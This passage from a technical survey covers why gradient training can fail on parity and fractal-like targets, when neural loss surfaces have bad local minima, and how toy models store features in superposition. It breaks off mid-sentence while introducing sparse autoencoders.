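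Training usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples (stochastic gradient descent), so the weights can change even where the exact gradient is zero. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that the loss is so flat that these random steps are very unlikely to reach a solution, but they do not prove it. Their corollary about "any gradient-based algorithm" is therefore broader than what they prove.

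They also trained networks on a two-dimensional version with five rounds, using 50,000 examples. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the rounds, a wide enough network of depth 5 reached almost zero error, and deeper networks beat shallower ones. Accuracy fell sharply when the negatives were concentrated in the finest gaps. This effect did not appear with a similar fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, once the network was wide enough, perhaps because five rounds made that problem too easy.

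From the theorem and experiments, they conjectured that if shallow networks can hardly beat guessing on a problem, gradient-based training of a deep network will fail on it too, even when the deep network can represent the solution. If so, depth helps in practice mainly on problems where a shallow network already does fairly well. The most dramatic depth separations would then be poor evidence for why deep networks work, since training could not exploit them.

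Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved part of the conjecture in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*. One of their examples is a version of Telgarsky's function that alternates between +1 and −1 on 2ⁿ equal intervals. A network of depth n can represent this function, but gradient descent from standard starting weights makes almost no progress in any reasonable number of steps. At those weights, the useful part of the gradient is the average of the function multiplied by quantities that vary much more slowly with the input, so neighbouring intervals nearly cancel. If such a quantity changes at a rate of at most L, the average is at most L/2ⁿ⁺¹, which for n = 50 is about L × 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

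The proof covers exact gradients and smooth activation functions but not ReLU. Malach and colleagues also explain why extending it to stochastic gradient descent would be hard. Stochastic gradient descent with one example per step can imitate any efficient learning algorithm if the network is suitably designed, so a general impossibility proof would have to rely on unproved assumptions from computational complexity.

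### Why the gradient hardly depends on the parity

Cancellation also makes training fail on parity, a much more natural function. A parity function returns +1 if the number of ones in a fixed subset of the d input bits is even and −1 if it is odd. XOR is the parity of two bits, with the outputs labelled differently. The d bits have 2ᵈ subsets, so there are 2ᵈ parity functions.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units on random inputs to compute the parity of a randomly chosen subset of its d input bits. A network of this size can represent every such parity, but training got harder as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than chance after a reasonable time.

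Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, because their product is the parity of the bits that belong to only one of the two subsets, and this is +1 as often as −1. So if h and h′ are different parities, the average of h(x)h′(x) over all inputs is zero.

Now let p(x) be the network's output at some fixed weights and let g(x) be the list of its derivatives with respect to each weight. For the loss ½E[(p(x) − h(x))²], where E means the average over inputs, the gradient is

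E[p(x)g(x)] − E[h(x)g(x)].

The first term is the same for every parity, so all the information about the hidden subset is in the second. For a single weight j, the second term is E[h(x)gⱼ(x)], the correlation between the derivative gⱼ and the parity h. Because the parities are uncorrelated with one another, they act like perpendicular directions. By the same reasoning as in Pythagoras' theorem, the squared correlations of gⱼ with all 2ᵈ parities add up to at most E[gⱼ(x)²]. Their average over the parities is therefore at most E[gⱼ(x)²]/2ᵈ. Adding up over all the weights gives

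average over h of ‖E[h(x)g(x)]‖² ≤ G²/2ᵈ,

where G² is an upper bound on E[‖g(x)‖²].

For d = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden subset typically has size at most G/32,768. With a batch of B examples, sampling noise is on the order of G/√B, so detecting this signal reliably would take about 2³⁰ examples per step, roughly a billion, which is also the number of possible inputs. A larger network does not solve the problem, because the bound holds for any architecture and 2ᵈ soon outgrows any reasonable increase in G.

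The bound is an average over parities, so it allows some of them to be easy. The parity of a single bit, for example, is a linear function of that bit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also point out that a parity known in advance poses no such difficulty, because a designer can choose an architecture that suits it. (Parity comes up again with transformers, for which people have written suitable weights by hand.)

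The bound also does not prove that stochastic gradient descent must fail, as *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) noted. One labelled example contains a good deal of information about the subset, and slightly more than d random examples are usually enough to work it out by solving linear equations. Averaging over many examples destroys this information. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) showed that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities efficiently with small enough batches and a carefully designed initialization. This initialization is chosen without knowledge of the parity, which closes the loophole in reachability. "Networks cannot learn parities" is therefore false as a claim about every possible initialization and training setup, but close to the truth for ordinary training on random parities with many bits.

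| Result | What it establishes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Universal approximation | Representable, for every continuous function | No limit on width; no training |
| Ten-fold tent map | Representable with 20 ReLUs in ten layers, but not with fewer than 1,023 in one | One explicit function; no training |
| Exact gradient descent on Telgarsky's function | Representable, but not reachable from standard starts | Smooth activations; exact gradients |
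| Ordinary training on random parities | Representable, with strong evidence against reliable | An average over parities |
| Small-batch training on parities | Reachable from a start chosen without knowing the parity | Specially designed start |
| Learning rule for networks without hidden units | Reliable, on every task with a solution | No hidden units |
| The 1985 XOR run | Actual | One run on one task |

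## Nonconvex loss surfaces without bad local minima

Two of the XOR runs of 1985 stopped at a spurious local minimum, and for years many researchers expected gradient descent to get stuck in large networks too, because a neural network's loss is not a convex function of its weights. Kawaguchi recounts in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) that this worry did much to shrink the field, because many researchers turned to models that need only convex optimization.

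A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. A convex function has no bad local minima, meaning local minima with a lower point elsewhere. The line from such a minimum to the lower point would slope downhill from the start, and the graph, which cannot rise above the line, would have to go downhill too, so the starting point would not be a minimum. Inferring that training will get stuck because the loss is nonconvex assumes the converse, that only convex functions lack bad local minima. A network with two weights shows that the converse is false.

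### Two weights, then three

Take a network with one input, one linear hidden unit, one linear output and no biases. With weights a and b it computes f(x) = abx. If the only training example is x = 1 with target 1, the loss is

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

The loss is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0). A convex loss could not be higher at the midpoint than at both endpoints, so this loss is nonconvex.

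Gradient descent can stop only at a critical point, where the gradient is zero. Here the gradient is

(2b(ab − 1), 2a(ab − 1)),

which vanishes if ab = 1, where the loss is zero, or if a and b are both zero. The origin is thus the only place to get stuck. The second derivatives at the origin form the matrix (the Hessian)

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | −2 |
| **b** | −2 | 0 |

with eigenvalues 2 and −2, which are the curvatures in two perpendicular directions. Along a = −b = t the loss is (1 + t²)² and rises. Along a = b = t it is (1 − t²)² and falls. The origin is a saddle point, not a minimum. With small enough steps, gradient descent ends there only if it starts exactly on the line a = −b, and a random start has probability zero of doing that. From any other start it reaches zero loss.

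Adding another linear layer makes the loss (abc − 1)², which also has no spurious minima. The gradient vanishes only where abc = 1 or where at least two of the weights are zero. Near any point where at least two weights are zero, some small change makes abc positive and lowers the loss. But all the second derivatives at the origin are now zero. Moving from there to a = b = c = 0.01 lowers the loss by about two millionths, compared with two ten-thousandths for the same move in the two-weight network.

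Training time depends heavily on the number of weights. If every weight starts at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.01, gradient descent takes about 200 steps to bring the weights to 0.5 when there are two of them, about 4,900 when there are three, and about 250,000 when there are four. None of these losses has a bad local minimum, so a loss without one can still be hard to train.

### Why deep linear networks have no bad minima

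A deep linear network applies one matrix after another, with no activation functions in between:

f(x) = W_{H+1} ⋯ W₂W₁x,

where H is the number of hidden layers. Like any stack of linear units, it can represent only linear functions. Researchers study it because the weights still multiply each other, as they do in real networks, and this alone makes the loss nonconvex.

Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that in a linear network with one hidden layer and squared error, every local minimum is global. They assumed that the input and output have the same size, that the hidden layer is narrower than both, and that certain matrices computed from the data are well behaved. They also conjectured that the result holds for more layers. Kawaguchi proved this in 2016 for any depth and hidden layers of any width. His theorem requires that there be no more outputs than inputs. If X is the matrix whose columns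 are the training inputs and Y is the matrix of targets, it also requires that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank and that YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ have distinct eigenvalues. Real data usually meet the conditions on rank and eigenvalues.

Kawaguchi also proved that every critical point other than a global minimum is a saddle. With one hidden layer, the loss curves downward in some direction at every saddle, as (ab − 1)² does at the origin. But some saddles have no such direction when there are two or more hidden layers, and the origin is an example for (abc − 1)².

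The main idea of such proofs can be shown in a few lines for a network with one hidden layer at least as wide as the output. Let E = W₂W₁X − Y be the matrix of errors. The derivative of the loss ½‖E‖² is W₂ᵀEXᵀ with respect to W₁ and EXᵀW₁ᵀ with respect to W₂, and both are zero at a local minimum. The aim is to show that EXᵀ = 0, which is the condition for the best linear fit because fitting a single matrix by least squares is a convex problem.

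1. If the rank of W₂ equals the number of outputs, then W₂ᵀEXᵀ = 0 is possible only if EXᵀ = 0, and the proof is finished.
2. If the rank is lower, some nonzero vector v satisfies W₂v = 0. For any small vector w, adding vwᵀ to W₁ then leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged, and with it the errors and the loss.
3. A point close enough to a local minimum and with the same loss is itself a local minimum. The derivative for W₂ must therefore be zero at the new point too, so EXᵀ(W₁ + vwᵀ)ᵀ = 0.
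4. Subtracting EXᵀW₁ᵀ = 0 leaves EXᵀwvᵀ = 0. Since v is not zero, EXᵀw = 0 for every small w, which means that EXᵀ = 0.

When the hidden layer is narrower than the output, the network may be unable to represent the best linear fit. Kawaguchi shows that every local minimum still gives the best fit possible for a matrix whose rank is at most the hidden layer's width. For deeper networks, he repeats the trick in step 2 one layer at a time, shifting weights without changing the loss.

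*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result from squared error to every convex differentiable loss, for networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input or the output. It also shows that a convex loss that is not differentiable everywhere can create bad local minima, even in a linear network.

A global minimum is only the best fit the network can represent. If a deep linear network with biases is trained on XOR, every local minimum of its loss is global, and at each one the network outputs 0.5 for all four inputs.

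Kawaguchi extended his theorem to ReLU networks, but only under the strong assumption that each path from an input to an output is switched on with the same probability, independently of the data and the weights. Averaging over these random switches removes the nonlinearity and leaves a deep linear network. It also removes what makes ReLUs useful, which is that whether they switch on depends on the input. The hand-written XOR network, for example, works only because its second hidden unit switches on for (1,1) and for no other input. Kawaguchi acknowledged that his theory "does not yet directly apply to the practical situation". He concluded more cautiously that any bad local minima in a deep network must come from its nonlinear activations.

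### ReLUs bring the bad minima back

In *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks*, Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016) built small datasets by hand on which a network's loss has strongly suboptimal local minima. These examples are much easier to dismiss as rare exceptions than the next two results.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that spurious local minima exist even in a problem that should have been favourable. The inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The target network sums the outputs of k ReLU units whose weight vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, and a second network of the same form, with n units, is trained to match it. If n = k, the second network can reach zero loss by copying the target. Several researchers had hoped to prove that this problem has no spurious minima, but it has them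 for every k from 6 to 20.

They found their witnesses by training. They ran gradient descent until it almost stopped at a loss well above zero. An almost-zero gradient proves nothing by itself, because the point might lie on a long, gentle slope. So at each such point w they computed a bound ε on the size of the gradient, the smallest curvature λ in any direction, and a bound B on how fast the curvature can change. Taylor's theorem then gives, for a step of length t in any direction u,

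F(w + tu) ≥ F(w) − εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6,

where F is the loss. If ε is small enough, the right-hand side exceeds F(w) at some small distance t. The loss is then higher everywhere on a small sphere around w than at its centre, so the lowest point inside the sphere is a local minimum. Since the loss cannot drop to zero within such a tiny distance, that minimum is spurious. They did the final checks in arithmetic with guaranteed precision, so that rounding errors could not invalidate the proof. For six units, this places a local minimum with a loss of at least 0.025 within about 10⁻⁷ of the point where gradient descent stopped.

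In that example, five units each nearly match one unit of the target, while the sixth points mostly away from the remaining target unit. In high dimensions, nearly all randomly chosen target networks of these sizes lead to such minima, because random vectors there are almost perpendicular to one another.

Safran and Shamir also counted how many of 1,000 random starts ended at a spurious minimum:

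| Units in the target | Same number of units trained | One extra unit trained |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

When the target and trained networks had 20 units each, 94% of the runs got stuck. With two or more extra units in the trained network, none did, in networks of up to 20 units. The results for one extra unit suggest that larger targets may need more spare units.

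In *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks*, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) avoid the unrealistic assumptions of Gaussian inputs and a known target network. They consider a network with one hidden layer of at least two ReLU units, one output and squared error. If the training inputs are all different and no linear function fits the targets perfectly, the loss has infinitely many spurious local minima. Almost every practical dataset with a single output meets these conditions.

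XOR meets them too, and their construction works on the nine-number network. To reproduce the best linear fit, set all four hidden weights to zero, the hidden biases to 1.5 and 1, the output weights to 1 and 0, and the output bias to −1. The network then computes

relu(1.5) + 0 × relu(1) − 1 = 0.5

for every input. Both hidden units are on for all four inputs, and a small enough change of the weights keeps them on. As long as they stay on, the ReLUs do nothing and the network is linear in its inputs, so it cannot beat the best linear fit. No small change lowers the loss, although the same architecture can reach zero.

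The general construction also finds the best linear fit and raises the hidden biases until every unit is on for every training example. The activation does not need to be flat on one side, as ReLU is. A slope of 1 for negative inputs and 1.000001 for positive ones is enough, so even a tiny kink removes the guarantee that linear networks have no bad local minima. For smooth activations such as the sigmoid, Yun and colleagues give a weaker result, a single dataset with a bad local minimum.

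Such a minimum can have a path out along which the loss never rises. In the XOR example, the second hidden unit has output weight 0, so its other weights can change by any amount without affecting the loss. Once they have changed so that the unit computes relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), a small negative output weight lowers the loss. Exact gradient descent does not take this path, because the gradient at the minimum is zero.

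### What training meets in practice

The loss (ab − 1)² is nonconvex, yet gradient descent succeeds on it. That one example still refutes the claim that gradient descent must get stuck on nonconvex losses, whatever we learn about ReLU networks. The theorems about linear networks also suggested a how-possibly explanation of real training, namely that it succeeds because the loss has no bad local minima. But the loss of a ReLU network does have bad local minima in nearly every practical case that Yun and colleagues cover, so the actual explanation must be different.

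Yun and colleagues proved only that bad minima exist. Their proof doesn't establish whether training ends at one, just as the existence of good weights doesn't establish that training finds them. Safran and Shamir showed that training can reach bad minima in networks of at most 20 units trained on artificial data.

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, looked for bad minima on real images. They first extended the construction to ReLU networks with any number of layers and outputs. Such a network inherits the local minima of a linear model, limited to the rank that its narrowest layer allows. They then trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the ten-class photograph collection, from several kinds of starting weights:

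| Starting weights | Loss before training | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| Default random weights | 4.60 | 0.006 |
| Copy of a trained linear classifier | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| All biases raised by 20 | 31.2 | 2.33 |
| Biases drawn between −50 and 50 | 51.4 | 2.32 |
| Biases drawn between −10 and 10, no momentum | 12.2 | 0.22 |

Momentum is a common addition to gradient descent that makes each step keep part of the previous one. A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of about 2.30, and two of these networks ended with slightly higher losses than that. Training from the default starting point brought the loss almost to zero.

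Goldblum and colleagues conclude that bad minima are easy to find with a poor choice of settings, and that ordinary training avoids them because people have tuned initializations and optimizers over many years. Their experiment supports the first claim well. The second is plausible, but testing a handful of initialization schemes cannot show how the good ones came about. They also verified their minima less rigorously than Safran and Shamir did. The network that began as a copy of the linear classifier still had a small nonzero gradient when training stopped. Still, the runs in the first two rows of the table used the same architecture and data, and only one succeeded, so the outcome depends on the starting point as well as the shape of the loss surface.

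### Better accounts of why training succeeds

Width is part of the reason training can avoid bad local minima. Earlier work studied networks with one very wide hidden layer whose starting weights densely cover the space of possible units. It showed that if gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges on such a network, it reaches a global minimum. Those theorems covered ReLU and bounded activations such as the sigmoid. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) extends them to GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, and to a single attention layer.

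The bad XOR minimum gives a rough idea of why this works. Adding a unit that computes relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with a small negative output weight, would lower the loss there. The two-unit network has no such unit, but a very wide network with random starting weights almost certainly has a unit close to this one, which training will strengthen. Wide networks still have bad minima of the kind that Yun and colleagues construct, but training from a dense start doesn't lead to them. This fits the effect of extra units in Safran and Shamir's runs. But the result that training "can converge only to a global minimum" doesn't establish how long convergence takes, or whether any actual network is wide enough.

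The step size matters too. Consider a loss ½λx², which has curvature λ. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, so if λ is above 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last one and gradient descent cannot settle into the minimum. Simon and colleagues write that in real networks, when every step uses the whole training set, the largest curvature rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near that value while the loss keeps falling. They cite work from 2025 in which gradient flow with an added penalty on curvature closely predicts the path of such training.

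Sharpness might help ordinary training avoid some bad minima. Goldblum and colleagues estimated the largest curvature at about 114,000 at the minimum they made by copying a linear classifier into the network, compared with 24 where the default run ended. Rescaling the weights can change such measurements, though. But in that experiment, the network that started at the sharp minimum stayed there.

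None of these accounts refers to the function the network is trained to learn. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that a full explanation must refer to this target. An explanation of successful training that applied equally to every target would wrongly predict success on parity, which ordinary gradient descent cannot learn efficiently. This problem does not appear in deep linear networks, because they cannot represent parity.

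Furman and colleagues analyse a toy model that can. In a tree tensor network, a node may take in several vectors and combine them with a map that is linear in each one separately, as multiplication is. The nodes form a tree, and a deep linear network is the special case where the tree is a single chain. If bits are written as +1 or −1, their parity is their product, so a tree of multiplications can compute it.

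They prove that, for every target such a network can represent, each local minimum is global if its weights have minimum norm (roughly, if they are no larger than the function requires). From any other point with too high a loss, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising along the way. Yet gradient descent on the average loss cannot learn parities in a number of steps polynomial in the number of inputs.

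The likely obstacle is a flat saddle, like the one that slowed descent on (abc − 1)². Furman and colleagues find a saddle near a half-learned parity of n inputs that is so flat that moving a small distance d from it lowers the loss by at most on the order of d^(n/2). With 40 inputs, a move of 0.1 would change the loss by on the order of 10⁻²⁰. They prove that this saddle exists and suggest, without proof, that such saddles are why hard targets are difficult to learn.

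This is a stronger objection to the old explanation than the discovery of bad minima in ReLU networks, because training could still fail even without bad minima. Whether it fails depends on the target. Simon and colleagues likewise expect the answer to depend on properties of natural data that researchers have yet to specify. One candidate is that partial progress on practical tasks already reduces error. A network that has found half of the relevant bits of a parity still predicts no better than chance, but one that has learned only to tell animals from vehicles already makes fewer mistakes on CIFAR-10. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz try to make part of this idea precise by conjecturing that gradient descent succeeds with a deep network only where a shallow one can already do better than guessing.

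## Features stored in superposition

Adding ReLUs to a linear network can create bad local minima, but it can also let the network store more. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this second effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* because trained networks are hard to interpret. A network is easier to understand if each hidden unit, or neuron, responds to one recognisable thing, such as a dog's snout in a picture. Some neurons do, but many others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated things.

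One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a bridge", and its direction is the vector it contributes to the hidden layer when the property is present. Others had suggested this explanation before 2022, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration in a neural network. They built a toy model in which superposition would be easy to see.

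### The model

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is active with probability p. An active feature takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an inactive one is 0. The network compresses x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstructs it:

h = Wx

x′ = relu(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of the matrix W is the direction Wᵢ of feature i. The network uses the same matrix to compress and reconstruct, so it reads feature i by taking the dot product of h with Wᵢ. If another feature j is active, it adds (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ to that reading. This unwanted term is called interference, and it is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. The loss is the expected squared error, summed over the features and weighted by their importance.

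Elhage and colleagues think of x as the activity of an imaginary larger network with one neuron per feature. Since they made up the features, they know exactly what the small network should be storing, which nobody knows for a language model.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has two equally important, independent features and a single hidden number. With W = [1, −1] and no bias, the hidden number is h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are relu(x₁ − x₂) and relu(x₂ − x₁).

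If only the first feature is active, the outputs are x₁ and relu(−x₁) = 0, which match the input exactly. Without the ReLU, the second output would be −x₁ and the expected loss would be 2p/3, which is higher than the loss from ignoring one of the features.

With the ReLU, errors occur only when both features are active, which has probability p². The output for the larger value is then the difference between the two, and the output for the smaller is zero, so both are wrong by the smaller value. The smaller of two independent uniform values has an average square of 1/6. The expected loss is therefore

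p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

The obvious alternative is to drop one feature. With W = [1, 0] the network reproduces x₁ exactly and outputs a constant for x₂. The best constant is the mean, p/2, and the remaining loss is the variance of x₂:

p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

Superposition has the lower loss when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which means p < 4/7.

| Probability that a feature is active | Both features in superposition | One feature dropped |
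|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 |
| 0.9 | 0.2700 | 0.0975 |

When features are rare, the benefit of storing one more is roughly proportional to p, while the harm from interference is proportional to p², because it occurs only when two features are present at once. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) makes the same comparison for larger networks and other distributions of values, and concludes that a network without superposition is never optimal when features are independent and rare.

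The threshold of 4/7 compares only two of the possible sets of weights. In a comment published with the original paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out the exact loss for networks without biases. He found another minimum, with both weights close to 1/√2, when the features are often active and both important. With both weights at 1/√2, each output is the average of x₁ and x₂, and the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for dropping a feature.

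Weights of 0.8 and 0.6 with suitable biases do slightly better. Without the ReLU they would tie with the other two arrangements, but the ReLU replaces some negative outputs with zero, which reduces the error because the true values are never negative. So the best possible arrangement doesn't change at 4/7, which is only where one hand-picked arrangement starts to do better than another.

### The phase diagram

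Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this two-feature problem while varying how often the features were active and how important the second feature was relative to the first (from a tenth to ten times as important). They trained ten networks at each setting, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The resulting diagram has three regions. In one the network ignores the second feature, in another it gives that feature the only dimension, and in the third it stores both in superposition.

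The same algebra gives the approximate boundaries. If the second feature has importance I, superposition costs (1 + I)p²/6 and dropping the second feature costs I(p/3 − p²/4). For I up to 1, superposition wins when

p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

This gives 4/7 again for equal importance, but only 0.16 for a feature a tenth as important. If the second feature is more important, the first is the one to drop, and the formula uses 1/I in place of I. Superposition is therefore advantageous when features are rare and similar in importance.

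The loss curves of two arrangements cross at a boundary, so the better arrangement switches abruptly. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a phase change in physics. McGrath's exact solution complicates the comparison, because between some regions the best weights change smoothly from one arrangement to the other. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the diagrams and reported that they look quite different with other activation functions. Superposition certainly occurs in these networks, but the position of the boundaries depends on how the toy model is designed.

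### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more features, the directions form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and did not represent the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, four features formed two opposite pairs. When each was zero 90% of the time, all five formed a pentagon.

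To study larger networks, they defined the share of a dimension that feature i gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes i itself. A feature with a direction perpendicular to all the others has a share of 1. Two opposite features of length 1 each get 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a shape:

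| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

These arrangements are also solutions, or parts of solutions, to the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electrons would arrange themselves on a sphere. Here, interference acts as the repulsion. The geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" to Elhage and colleagues, who suspected that it was at least partly peculiar to their toy model.

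Training found these shapes, so the result shows more than that suitable weights exist. But gradient descent did not easily move from one shape to another with a lower loss. Getting clean results in two dimensions required training each network several times and keeping the best run. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that training can reach these shapes than that it usually does.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also showed that a network can compute with features in superposition. In its example, a network with 40 neurons learned to output the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were often active, each neuron handled a single feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, until all of them were. This gives a how-possibly explanation of polysemantic neurons in a network small enough that its weights can be read.

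Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition to carry over, along with the mixture of polysemantic and single-meaning neurons, but were much less sure about the geometry. As evidence that superposition carries over, they pointed out that the later layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, contain more polysemantic neurons. The toy model predicts more superposition for rarer features, and later layers probably detect rarer things. This is a weak test of the prediction because it relies on a guess about how rare the features are.

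### When features occur together

The two-feature calculation assumed that the features were independent. In text they rarely are. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together, for example, while other pairs of words almost never do. Changing only this assumption changes which weights are best. Suppose that each feature is still active 10% of the time:

| Weights | Independent | Always active together | Never active together |
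|---|---|---|---|
| [1, −1] | 0.0033 | 0.0333 | 0 |
| [1, 0], with the mean for the second feature | 0.0308 | 0.0308 | 0.0308 |
| [1/√2, 1/√2] | 0.0308 | 0.0083 | 0.0333 |

Even in the middle column, the two features have independent values when they are active. Opposite directions work very well for features that are never active together, but they are the worst of the three options for features that always are. Giving those features the same direction works much better, because the presence of one is good evidence for the other. If their values were also always equal, the last row would have no error.

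The original paper included small experiments of this sort, in which correlated features ended up side by side when there was no room for them to be perpendicular. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, applied the same network to real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a Wikipedia passage. Here interference often helped. In the trained network, the presence of "December" raised the output for "Christmas", usually correctly. For 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better from "Beatles" and the surrounding words together than from "Beatles" alone. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed many of the false positives.

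The geometry changed too. The twelve months formed a circle and related words formed clusters, as other researchers had found in language models. The original toy's regular shapes explained neither pattern. The clusters were clear with 200 hidden dimensions, faded at 800, and returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The two-feature example suggests why. Weight decay favours the weights [1/√2, 1/√2], whose squares add up to 1, over [1, −1], whose squares add up to 2.

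Prieto and colleagues call such arrangements linear superposition, because a decoder without a ReLU can recover the features. On their definition even a purely linear network can have superposition, whereas on the 2022 definition superposition requires a nonlinearity.

A circle can also arise for reasons unrelated to superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to predict the direction from one American city to another. Its internal vectors formed a map of the United States, because it stored each city's coordinates as two numbers. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the part of the vectors that carried the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed that part. So we can't tell from the shape alone whether a network has packed correlated features together or is calculating with a quantity that has that shape.

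### What happens with thousands of features

Guo and colleagues returned to independent features but used 10,000 of them, with 50 active on average. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and the other with directions of almost zero length, although all the features were equally common and equally important. Wider networks represented more features, and above a critical width they represented all of them. There were always more represented features than dimensions, so there was superposition both below and above the critical width.

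The critical width comes from comparing two costs. Let E be the average number of active features. Leaving features out costs an amount proportional to E, whatever the width. Representing all of them costs roughly E²/m, because each active feature interferes with the others and a wider network makes their directions more nearly perpendicular. (Both costs here leave out a common factor of 1/n, and the second also leaves out a logarithm.) The two are similar when m is on the order of

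E log(n/E).

For 50 active features out of 10,000, this is about 265, up to a constant factor. If some features are more common than others, the network represents the common ones first and needs a greater width to represent them all.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, leave training out and study how many features can be active before the network can no longer identify them, with inputs simplified to zeros and ones. The answer depends heavily on whether the network must succeed on every input or on nearly every input. Well-chosen directions in m dimensions overlap by about 1/√m. In the worst case, the interference from k active features all has the same sign and adds up to about k/√m, so recovery fails once k is on the order of √m. For randomly chosen features, positive and negative terms mostly cancel and leave about √(k/m). Recovery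 then works for up to about m/log n active features, where n is the total number of features. In a wide network, this is far more than √m. A network can therefore fail on a specially chosen input and still succeed on almost all inputs.

In *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues look for a general rule behind the shapes. They use the matrix F = WWᵀ and its eigenspaces, each a set of directions that F stretches by the same factor. Suppose five features occupy three dimensions. Three form a triangle in a plane, and two form an opposite pair along the remaining axis. F stretches the plane by 3/2 and the axis by 2. The share of a feature of length 1 is one divided by its factor, so each feature in the triangle gets 2/3 of a dimension and each feature in the pair gets 1/2. The shares add up to 3, the number of dimensions.

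They prove that whenever the shares add up to the number of dimensions, every feature lies in a single eigenspace. Features in different eigenspaces are perpendicular and do not interfere. In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features, the shares' total came close to the number of dimensions, with slight deviations when the features were very rare.

This explains the shapes that Elhage and colleagues found, but it explains less about a large network in which thousands of directions are spread evenly. In such a network, F stretches every direction equally, the shares still add up to the number of dimensions, and all the features lie in one huge eigenspace. The condition is also an assumption about any trained model, as Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge, because they verified it only in toy models.

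### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic. But a layer can have polysemantic neurons without having more features than neurons. For example, in a layer with two neurons, one feature could have the direction (1, 1)/√2 and another the direction (1, −1)/√2. Both neurons respond to both features, but there is no superposition, because the directions are perpendicular and there are only as many features as dimensions. Elhage and colleagues argue that an activation function, which acts on each neuron separately, encourages features to line up with neurons, but they note that it does not guarantee this.

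Chance is another route. In *What causes polysemanticity?* (2023), Lecomte and colleagues proposed that neurons can acquire several meanings for incidental reasons, even when there is room to keep the features apart. A simple calculation makes the idea plausible. Suppose that training strengthens whichever neuron happened to respond most to a feature at the random start. If 100 features each settle on one of 1,000 neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is

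(100 × 99/2)/1,000 ≈ 5,

although there are ten times as many neurons as features.

If neurons are polysemantic only because the layer has too few of them, widening it should remove the polysemanticity once there is a neuron for every feature. Chance collisions would persist in much wider layers. In this example, it takes nearly 5,000 neurons to bring the expected number of shared pairs down to one. Polysemantic neurons in a trained model are therefore poor evidence for superposition unless something rules out these other causes.

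### Looking for features in a language model

Dictionary learning is an attempt to find the features directly. Researchers record the vectors inside a trained model and train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. If v is a recorded vector, the autoencoder computes

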